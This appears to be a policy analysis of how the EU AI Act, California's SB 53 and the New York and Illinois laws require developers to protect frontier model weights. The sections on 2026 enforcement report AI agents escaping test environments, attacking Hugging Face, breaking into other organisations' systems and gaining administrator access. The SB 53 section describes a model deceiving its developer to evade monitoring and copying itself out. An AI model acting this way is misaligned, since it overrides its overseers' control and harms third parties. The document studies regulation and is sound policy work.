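The Commission's standard for "the most advanced models" rises as the leading models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had a weak case for falling below that standard in 2024, but the case for a new model of that size gets stronger each year. A moving standard makes sense for duties such as evaluating a new model's risks, but less so for security. A model that can help design a pathogen is just as useful to a thief after a competitor builds a better one, unless the thief can get the better one too.

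The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of business users.

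The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models can be dangerous too. But the duty to secure a designated model begins only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. By then the weights already exist, and the model may have been on sale for months.

A small model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities by definition, so under the guidelines its provider must meet the full set of duties as soon as the model has those capabilities. But until the Commission adopts other indicators, only compute triggers the duty to notify, so a provider could be legally required to secure a model that the Commission does not know about.

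### When the duty begins

It is unclear whether the Act protects a model's weights during training. One can reasonably argue that its cybersecurity duty starts when the main training run begins, when the model crosses 10^25 FLOP, or when the model is released.

Recital 115 supports the earliest date, since it describes security "along the entire model lifecycle". The European Commission takes the lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, and expects providers to estimate their training compute before then. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, and otherwise has to monitor its compute throughout the model's life in case later training takes it past that threshold. It would be odd for the EU to require notice this early but not require providers to protect the weights until release.

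Under paragraph 27 of the same guidelines, however, the obligations apply from the moment a model meets one of the conditions for the class. A model in its first week of training is far less capable than the leading models and has probably not used 10^25 FLOP. If paragraph 27 governs, the duty begins when the running total crosses that threshold. How early this happens depends on the size of the run. At a steady pace, a 90-day run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cross on the tenth day, when there is little worth stealing, while one of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would not cross until day 75, when most of the valuable work is done.

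Developers can argue that the duty begins only at release. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release from the Act, and under recital 97, providers' obligations apply once their models are on the market. On this reading, a company could train a model with poor security as long as it improved its defences by release. A model kept purely for internal research would never come under the duty.

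The words "if appropriate" in recital 115 add to the confusion because they come between "its physical infrastructure" and "along the entire model lifecycle" and could qualify either. A developer could read them as permission to leave the early stages of training unprotected.

Starting a developer's duties at release fits the Act's definitions best, but it makes it hard to explain why the Commission must be notified of a model during training. One way to reconcile the texts is that the Commission can act against a developer only after release, but can then hold it responsible for security during the whole lifecycle. A company planning to sell its model in the EU would then have good reason to protect the weights from the start, while a model that never reached the market would remain outside the law.

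The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, though they don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that plans to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and sell it in Europe would take a considerable risk by leaving the weights unprotected until launch.

### What the code of practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, partly specifies what "adequate" means. It sets out ten safety and security commitments for companies that choose to sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence.

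Under Commitment 6, on security, signatories agree to protect their models well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. Each developer first defines a Security Goal, stating which attackers its defences must stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The developer must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

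Under the code, a developer therefore has to protect against foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack. A company with one of the world's best models could hardly deny expecting this, but a company with a middling model could. The code gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, no fixed standard for disputing that claim.

Appendix 4 of the code lists the measures that developers should take to meet their goal. Most of the measures that directly concern weights apply to unreleased weights.

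| Aim | Main measures in Appendix 4 |
|---|---|
| Keep track of every copy | A secure register of all devices and places that hold the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Make a stolen file useless | Encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
| Protect the weights in use | Confidential computing, "as appropriate" |
| Limit access | Explicit approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months, and limits on the rate of output |
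| Stop insiders | Background checks, staff training, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out |
| Test the defences | Simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, a team that watches for intrusions, and external reviews |

Encryption protects weights in storage, but chips need them decrypted to run the model. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside an isolated area of its hardware, which even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before releasing the keys, the weights' owner can also verify that the hardware is running the approved software.

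Output limits work because model weights are large files. A thief who has broken in could send a terabyte of weights over a ten-gigabit connection in under 15 minutes. If the connection were limited to one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, and the developer would have a fair chance of noticing it.

On RAND's scale, the list looks like SL2 with parts of SL3. It omits SL5's isolated network and the independent layers of security that RAND specifies from SL3 upwards. Some measures are also easy to avoid. For example, developers need external security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and a company is unlikely to conclude that about itself. Developers can also replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, if they explain the substitution in the Model Report they send to the AI Office before release.

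### Staging and the exemption for weaker models

The code lets developers introduce the required measures in stages as a model's capabilities grow. Once a model's training compute brings it under the Act, the level of security a signatory must have at a given time depends largely on the model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler had recommended using compute and capability in much the same way.

Staging is risky because a model may improve faster than its developer can build defences. Samwald and colleagues address this partly through the framework, a document in which each signatory describes how it manages systemic risks. The framework must list the security measures needed at each level of capability and estimate when the signatory will have a model at a higher level than any it has now. The signatory must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. If it estimates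 its compute on the day a run begins and takes the full two weeks to notify, the framework is due six weeks into the run.

Such a forecast gives a developer time to prepare, but Commitment 6 sets no date by which the developer must start work on the stronger defences. A developer could correctly predict that it will need much stronger security in 18 months and still be unprepared by then.

Commitment 6 also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free, and the developer can spend its security budget elsewhere. For the same reason, the commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights.

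The exemption may be hard to apply because Samwald and colleagues do not specify in Commitment 6 how to compare two models with different strengths. A closed model that is worse than a downloadable one at mathematics and general knowledge but better at designing proteins still has weights worth protecting, so the sensible reading is that the exemption covers a closed model only if it is inferior in every dangerous capability. A developer that wants to save money could instead compare the models' average benchmark scores.

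The exemption also affects when the duty starts. Every model begins training with no abilities, and for a while it remains weaker than the best downloadable model. Read literally, the exemption covers it during that time, so the code's security commitment begins only when the model overtakes the best open weights. A half-trained model may look harmless, but a thief with enough chips could finish the training. Samwald and colleagues require developers to consider *expected* capabilities when they define the Security Goal, and it would make sense to judge the exemption the same way.

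Each open release that beats the previous best may exempt more closed models from the commitment, wherever its publisher is based. The exemption is in the code but not in the Act, so the Commission could in principle still find a developer's security inadequate under Article 55, although it would struggle to explain why the theft of a model inferior to an openly available one mattered.

### How SL3 disappeared from the requirements

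The third draft of the code, from March 2025, was stricter. It called for developers to meet at least RAND's SL3 (defences against organised criminals and insiders) or an equivalent, and gave SL4 and SL5 as examples of higher goals. The final text no longer requires any particular level, but cites RAND's report as an example of the guidance against which developers can compare their defences in the Model Report.

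Developers and their trade associations had complained throughout the drafting that the code was too prescriptive and went further than the Act, and they wanted to choose their own methods. Civil-society groups and many safety researchers wanted firm minimum requirements that outsiders could check, and worried that successive drafts were dropping them.

The developers had a reasonable case against requiring SL3, since RAND had not meant its levels as legal requirements. The EU threshold is also low. A company that had spent $10 million on training might have had to pay for defences designed for the most valuable models in the world, even if nobody had much reason to steal its model. And a law that refers to a 2024 report may require the wrong measures a few years later.

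A developer that sets its own Security Goal can set it too low. It could plan only for unsophisticated criminals, defend itself competently against them and claim to have met the goal. As a safeguard, the code requires that the remaining risk of theft be acceptable and that the developer justify its conclusion to the AI Office. The AI Office then has to argue about which attackers the developer should have expected, which is harder than checking its defences against a list. A developer that pays for strong security also has no assurance that its competitors must do the same.

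The exemption for weaker models somewhat undermines the developers' objection, because it limits the commitment to models that a thief could not replace with a free download. For these models, SL3 would have been a fairly modest minimum. The final code could have kept it while still letting developers show that they had reached an equivalent level by other means.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

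The Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Amazon also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 6, and rejected the copyright chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list when the Commission first published it in August 2025.

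A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that its security is adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the differences. It can also expect more questions from the AI Office, because the office will know less about how it works. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office as expecting a provider either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The voluntary code has therefore become close to a benchmark even for companies that haven't signed it.

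A non-signatory does not have to set a Security Goal and could argue that "adequate" means less than Appendix 4 requires. But it would have to make that argument to the Commission, which can fine it, and could not rely on a method the Commission has already accepted.

### The first requests for information

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*), so €15 million is the maximum for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Only the Commission, not national authorities, can enforce these duties.

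Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. So even after the Commission received its enforcement powers, a company could have weak security for an older model without breaching the Act, but not for a new one.

The Commission used its powers almost at once. The best available date for its first requests for information is Monday 24 August, given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August as an event of that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents,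 l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* places on the weekend after the requests.

The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies about security and copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq both connect that figure with the copyright questions, so it may not be the number of companies that had to answer questions about security. The Commission has not published that number or the companies' names, though Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on their duties under Article 55.

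Some of those questions concerned the subject of Article 55(1)(d). Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to be sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and in particular could prevent humans or AI from stealing them. She said the Commission had not asked every provider, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also called them simple requests when he declined to name the companies, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Providers are still legally obliged to answer, Euractiv reports, but the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering. Mondaq describes a different kind of simple request, which nobody has to answer,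 for certain finished AI systems. These systems come under different rules from the models inside them.

By November the companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was studying their replies, Virkkunen said in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Neither the replies nor any assessment of them is public. The Commission has not announced a finding or a fine over the security of any company's model weights, so companies don't know what security measures it will accept as adequate.

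### Models that escaped during testing

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have since taken up much of the Commission's attention. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

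Both incidents are relevant to Commitment 6, although in neither did an outsider steal a developer's weights. Appendix 4 treats a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat, and prescribes isolated test environments as the remedy. An environment that fails to stop an agent from attacking other companies may also fail to stop it from sending its weights to an outside server.

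The AI Office sent the two companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report of 14 October. Sources again disagree on the dates. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, also says that it was in October that the Commission asked about the incidents. But on 9 November ECO quoted Virkkunen as saying that specific questions about them had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. There may have been two rounds, since KultureGeek reports two requests to each company. It dates the companies' replies to 24 November.

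Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but she complained that it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

According to Bloomberg, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies before the end of 2026, or possibly in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

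The incidents have also turned the uncertainty about when the Act's duties begin into a practical dispute. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The companies could rely on the exemption for pre-release research and development, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The exemption is a weaker defence for any model that was already on sale when its developer tested it.

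If the Commission opens a case about an unreleased model, it will have to argue that Article 55 applies before release. The same argument would extend the security duty to weights in training, because Article 55 requires the same providers both to assess risk and to protect the model. If the Court of Justice rejected that argument, the Act would not require developers to protect a new model's weights until they put it on the market.

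## SB 53: a duty to publish and follow a security policy

California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets each large developer decide how to protect its model weights, but the developer must publish its policy and can be fined for not following it. The EU AI Act instead requires "adequate" cybersecurity and leaves the European Commission to judge whether a company has achieved it.

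### From the veto to the bill

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group and asked it for rules based on evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had argued against SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommends an approach called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state trusts developers to choose their own safeguards but requires them to disclose their choices. Independent evaluators, incident reports and whistleblowers provide a check on developers' claims.

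The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes the group's advice on thresholds. The group concluded that no single measure suits every rule, because thresholds differ in how early a developer can tell whether it is above them, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Lawmakers should therefore be able to change both what a threshold measures and its value. The group also cautioned against customary thresholds based on the developer rather than the model. A small company can build an influential and risky model, as China's DeepSeek had shown, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

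Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and expanded it in July to follow the group's recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the bill as turning promises the leading developers had already made into law. In early September, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

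The revenue threshold goes against the working group's advice. Half of the group's objection applies to SB 53, because a small company with a dangerous model is exempt from the security duty. The other half does not apply, because even a company with billions in revenue, such as a supermarket chain, has no duties under the law unless it also trains a very large model.

### Which developers fall under the law

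SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks, so a model trained only on DNA sequences would probably fall outside the law, as it does in the EU.

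The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, a point that SB 1047 had left open. A model can therefore cross the threshold gradually. If it started at 8 × 10^25 operations and each update added 7 × 10^24, it would become a frontier model with the third update, possibly long after its release.

A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so a start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute does not qualify. Only "large" frontier developers have to write a security policy. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

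| Under SB 53 | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework that includes weight security | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts only | Basic facts, risk assessments and steps taken under the framework |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
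| Civil penalty in the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A well-funded laboratory with annual revenue of $500 million or less could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have no duty under SB 53 to protect the model's weights. If its revenue first passed that amount in 2027, the duty would begin in January 2028.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to this gap and cited DeepSeek. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the compute threshold, which outside analysts thought only a few models had exceeded by then. But DeepSeek is a poor example for weight security, because it publishes its weights and a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. The gap matters more for a well-funded company that has little revenue and keeps its weights secret.

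### What the security policy must contain

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Item (7) covers its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers only have to say "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could promise only to meet SL1, the lowest level on RAND's scale, and still comply. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable" protections that took account of foreign intelligence services.

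A developer must keep the promises in its framework. If the framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, and a manager lets an engineer make copies without those approvals, the company has violated the law even if nobody steals anything. If the framework promises only "industry-leading security", the state would struggle to prove a violation. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to write in general terms, which makes the published policy less useful to everyone else.

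Other provisions discourage vagueness. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so a developer would have to address a recognised standard for weight security if one existed. A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also summarise the steps it took under the framework for that model.

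SB 53 does not define "unreleased." The better reading is that the duty in item (7) lasts until the developer publishes the weights. The item is about weights, and a company that sells access to a model over the internet has not released its weights. Those weights are also as valuable to a thief after launch as before. A developer might argue that the duty ends on the day customers can first use the model, because the act elsewhere requires developers to publish a model's "release date," which for a closed model is that day.

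### Weights still in training

A "frontier developer" includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A company with enough revenue therefore becomes a large frontier developer on the day it starts its first training run of that size. It needs a framework that day, because the act provides no grace period.

The act is less clear about whether the framework has to protect the weights the run is producing. It defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. Read literally, the act would not require the security policy to cover a new model until its training had used more than 10^26 operations. A 90-day run of 2 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace would reach that threshold on day 45.

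However, nobody can initiate the training of a model that by definition already exists, so the literal reading would give the words about initiating and intending almost no effect. Courts avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risks from the "development" and "storage" of frontier models, and courts must construe the act liberally. A court would therefore probably treat a model as a frontier model from the start of a training run that the developer intends to take past the threshold. A developer facing a penalty could still argue that it had followed the statute's literal wording.

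If a company already has a frontier model and its own framework promises to protect every copy saved during training, the company has to do so from the first day of training, whatever the statutory definitions mean.

SB 53 gives a company no legal reason to strengthen its security before it starts training its first large model. It requires a security policy only on the day training begins, whereas SB 1047 would have required protections before then. The company must also have implemented whatever the policy describes, so the easiest way to comply is to describe the defences it already has.

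Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has a rule for a company that changes its plan during a training run. If the company decides to continue past 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision. The date of that decision would be hard to prove without access to the company's internal messages.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights, the company would have nothing to report in this category until the theft had led to death or injury. Even then, the company might never learn that the attacker had used its model.

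The other kinds of critical safety incident add little. They include loss of control of a model that results in injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if a critical safety incident poses that risk.

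The last category of reportable incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If no one were injured, a developer could therefore have to report a model that used deception to evade monitoring and copied itself to an outside server, but not a spy's theft of the same weights.

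In the September amendments, legislators narrowed the reporting duty so that several kinds of incident count only if they actually cause harm. This reduces trivial reports, and companies have good reason to worry about a state office holding details of their weaknesses. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the state could have received news of thefts in confidence. SB 1047 would have required a report if an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper on how California should carry out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

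From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because of the injury condition, thefts of weights could occur without appearing in the summary.

### Redactions, penalties and the Attorney General

A developer may redact its published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

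Companies will probably redact the section on weight security most heavily, and some of these redactions are reasonable. For example, a company can disclose that it limits how fast data leaves the servers holding its weights but withhold the limit itself. If it redacts all mention of the measure, outsiders cannot tell whether it has promised anything. The redacted text presumably still binds the company, since the redactions apply only to the published copy. SB 1047 would have entitled the Attorney General to unredacted documents on request. SB 53 has no such provision, so he would have to use his general subpoena power.

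A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish a compliant document or report an incident, makes a false statement the act prohibits, or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The amount depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.4% to 1% of the cost of a training run at the compute threshold. The act does not define a single violation, so a court would have to decide whether a month of poor security counts as one violation or thirty.

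Because no auditor checks compliance, the Attorney General is most likely to learn of a violation from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. The Labor Code defines these incidents more broadly for this purpose, to include attacks on model weights that cause loss of or damage to property. An engineer who guards the weights would almost certainly be protected. Outside contractors would not, because legislators removed them from the bill in September, although a developer may well hire contractors to test its defences.

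### The argument over disclosure

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that without it, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Before 2026, a company could quietly abandon a voluntary security policy, but now it must either follow the policy or publicly replace it.

Critics can answer that each company sets its own minimum standard and may lower it. After a material change, a developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval. A company that found its promised defences too expensive could promise weaker ones. Defenders of the law reply that publishing a weaker framework alerts customers, competitors and legislators. This is convincing when the change is obvious, but less so if a company quietly replaces "two independent layers of security" with "layered security".

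Disclosure also leaves room for disagreement about what works, such as that among RAND's experts. A legislature that wrote detailed measures into law might choose the wrong ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that regulating too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting too long leaves society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules, since companies have much of the technical expertise. But the most useful evidence about weight security would come from successful thefts, which companies mostly don't have to report, and from detailed descriptions of defences, which they may redact.

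A written policy also costs much less than an isolated data centre, and few companies have to write one. The trade associations nevertheless considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. A correction period would be reasonable for a missing web page, but it would help little after weights had been stolen.

The lack of an audit is harder to defend, because the working group had asked for verification as well as trust. Supporters can point to the whistleblower rules and to the requirement that each framework describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but a developer that uses very little outside assessment could meet that requirement by saying so. The state still needs a way to check whether a company protects its weights as promised, which disclosure alone does not provide.

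### Allegations and lawsuits in 2026

The first public accusations under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's compliance with its own policies. In February, a watchdog claimed that the company's latest model release had violated the law, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit, alleged at least three violations.

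Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain the September complaint. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released two versions of GPT-5.6, and then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks.

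This dispute is about risk assessments, but the same problem could arise with weight security. A company may describe its defences in several documents, and the state can penalise it for breaking a promise only if that promise is part of the framework that SB 53 requires.

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led OpenAI to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack also prompted action by Attorney General Rob Bonta, who announced a subpoena at the end of September as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

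On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

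The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta probably relied on older laws for practical reasons. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, and he also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI. The attack injured nobody, so it would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes.

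Bonta alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. He does not say in that passage that they reached any model weights, but an attacker with such access may be able to get past many of the controls that protect the weights. He also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these claims in court. If his account of the subpoenas is accurate, it suggests that a subpoena might be a slow way to obtain the unredacted security section of a framework.

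### The yearly review of definitions

Section 22757.14 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. Its first report to the Legislature is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and any change needs a new statute. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

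The department must consider how well developers can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, whether the law will apply to them, and it should aim to let them find out earlier where possible. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and outsiders can verify. These criteria closely follow the working group's comparison of thresholds.

They favour the existing triggers because a developer knows its planned compute and last year's revenue before training starts, but not what the model will be able to do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless expected that the department might recommend criteria based on capabilities, because more efficient training could produce dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations. The department could meet both aims by keeping the compute threshold and adding a capability test for models below it, though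 the developers of those models would learn of their duties later.

The department is also instructed to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier" of development, which could weaken weight security. If training runs keep growing and the Legislature raises the threshold to 10^27 operations, a company whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 would no longer need a security policy under SB 53, even though its weights would be no less dangerous if stolen. Legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left that problem to later legislation. California statutes ordinarily take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change made in response to the first report would probably not apply before 2028.

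## New York, Illinois and California's proposals for security standards, to November 2026

New York and Illinois have passed laws based on California's SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Both laws let a large developer choose how to protect its model weights and then require it to follow through, and Illinois also requires an independent audit from 2028. In November 2026, California's government proposed going further by having the state write security standards.

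South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks and respond to safety incidents, but the act contains no separate duty to secure model weights.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after negotiation

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. As in SB 1047, the main test for a covered model combined compute and cost. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. The act's duties applied to "large developers", companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computation for such models.

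Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections for the models under the developer's control against unauthorised access that could lead to critical harm, including access by sophisticated actors. The developer would have chosen the measures, but the state could have argued that they were not reasonable.

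The New York bill, however, required a protocol only before deployment, whereas SB 1047 would have required protections before training began. A company training its first frontier model would therefore not have needed a protocol until launch, but one that already had a frontier model on sale would have needed a protocol that arguably covered its next model during training.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amended act follows the approach of California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. The amendments replaced the test of spending on computation with a revenue test of $500 million. They also replaced the protocol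 and its "reasonable" protections with a framework that describes the developer's own approach to security. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Hochul presented the rewrite as a common standard for two leading technology states while Washington failed to act. An identical framework reduces the cost of obeying different rules in different states, which developers had complained about. But the wish for uniformity doesn't explain why New York gave up its outside standard for security, since the two states could have shared a stricter text just as easily. The rewrite probably improved the timing of the duty, because under SB 53's approach a company needs a framework once it qualifies as a large frontier developer, which can happen at the start of a training run.

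### Illinois: the same words on weights

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that SB 315 closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

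Under section 10(a)(7) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. It must also implement and comply with that framework. The Act's revenue test and method of counting compute match California's.

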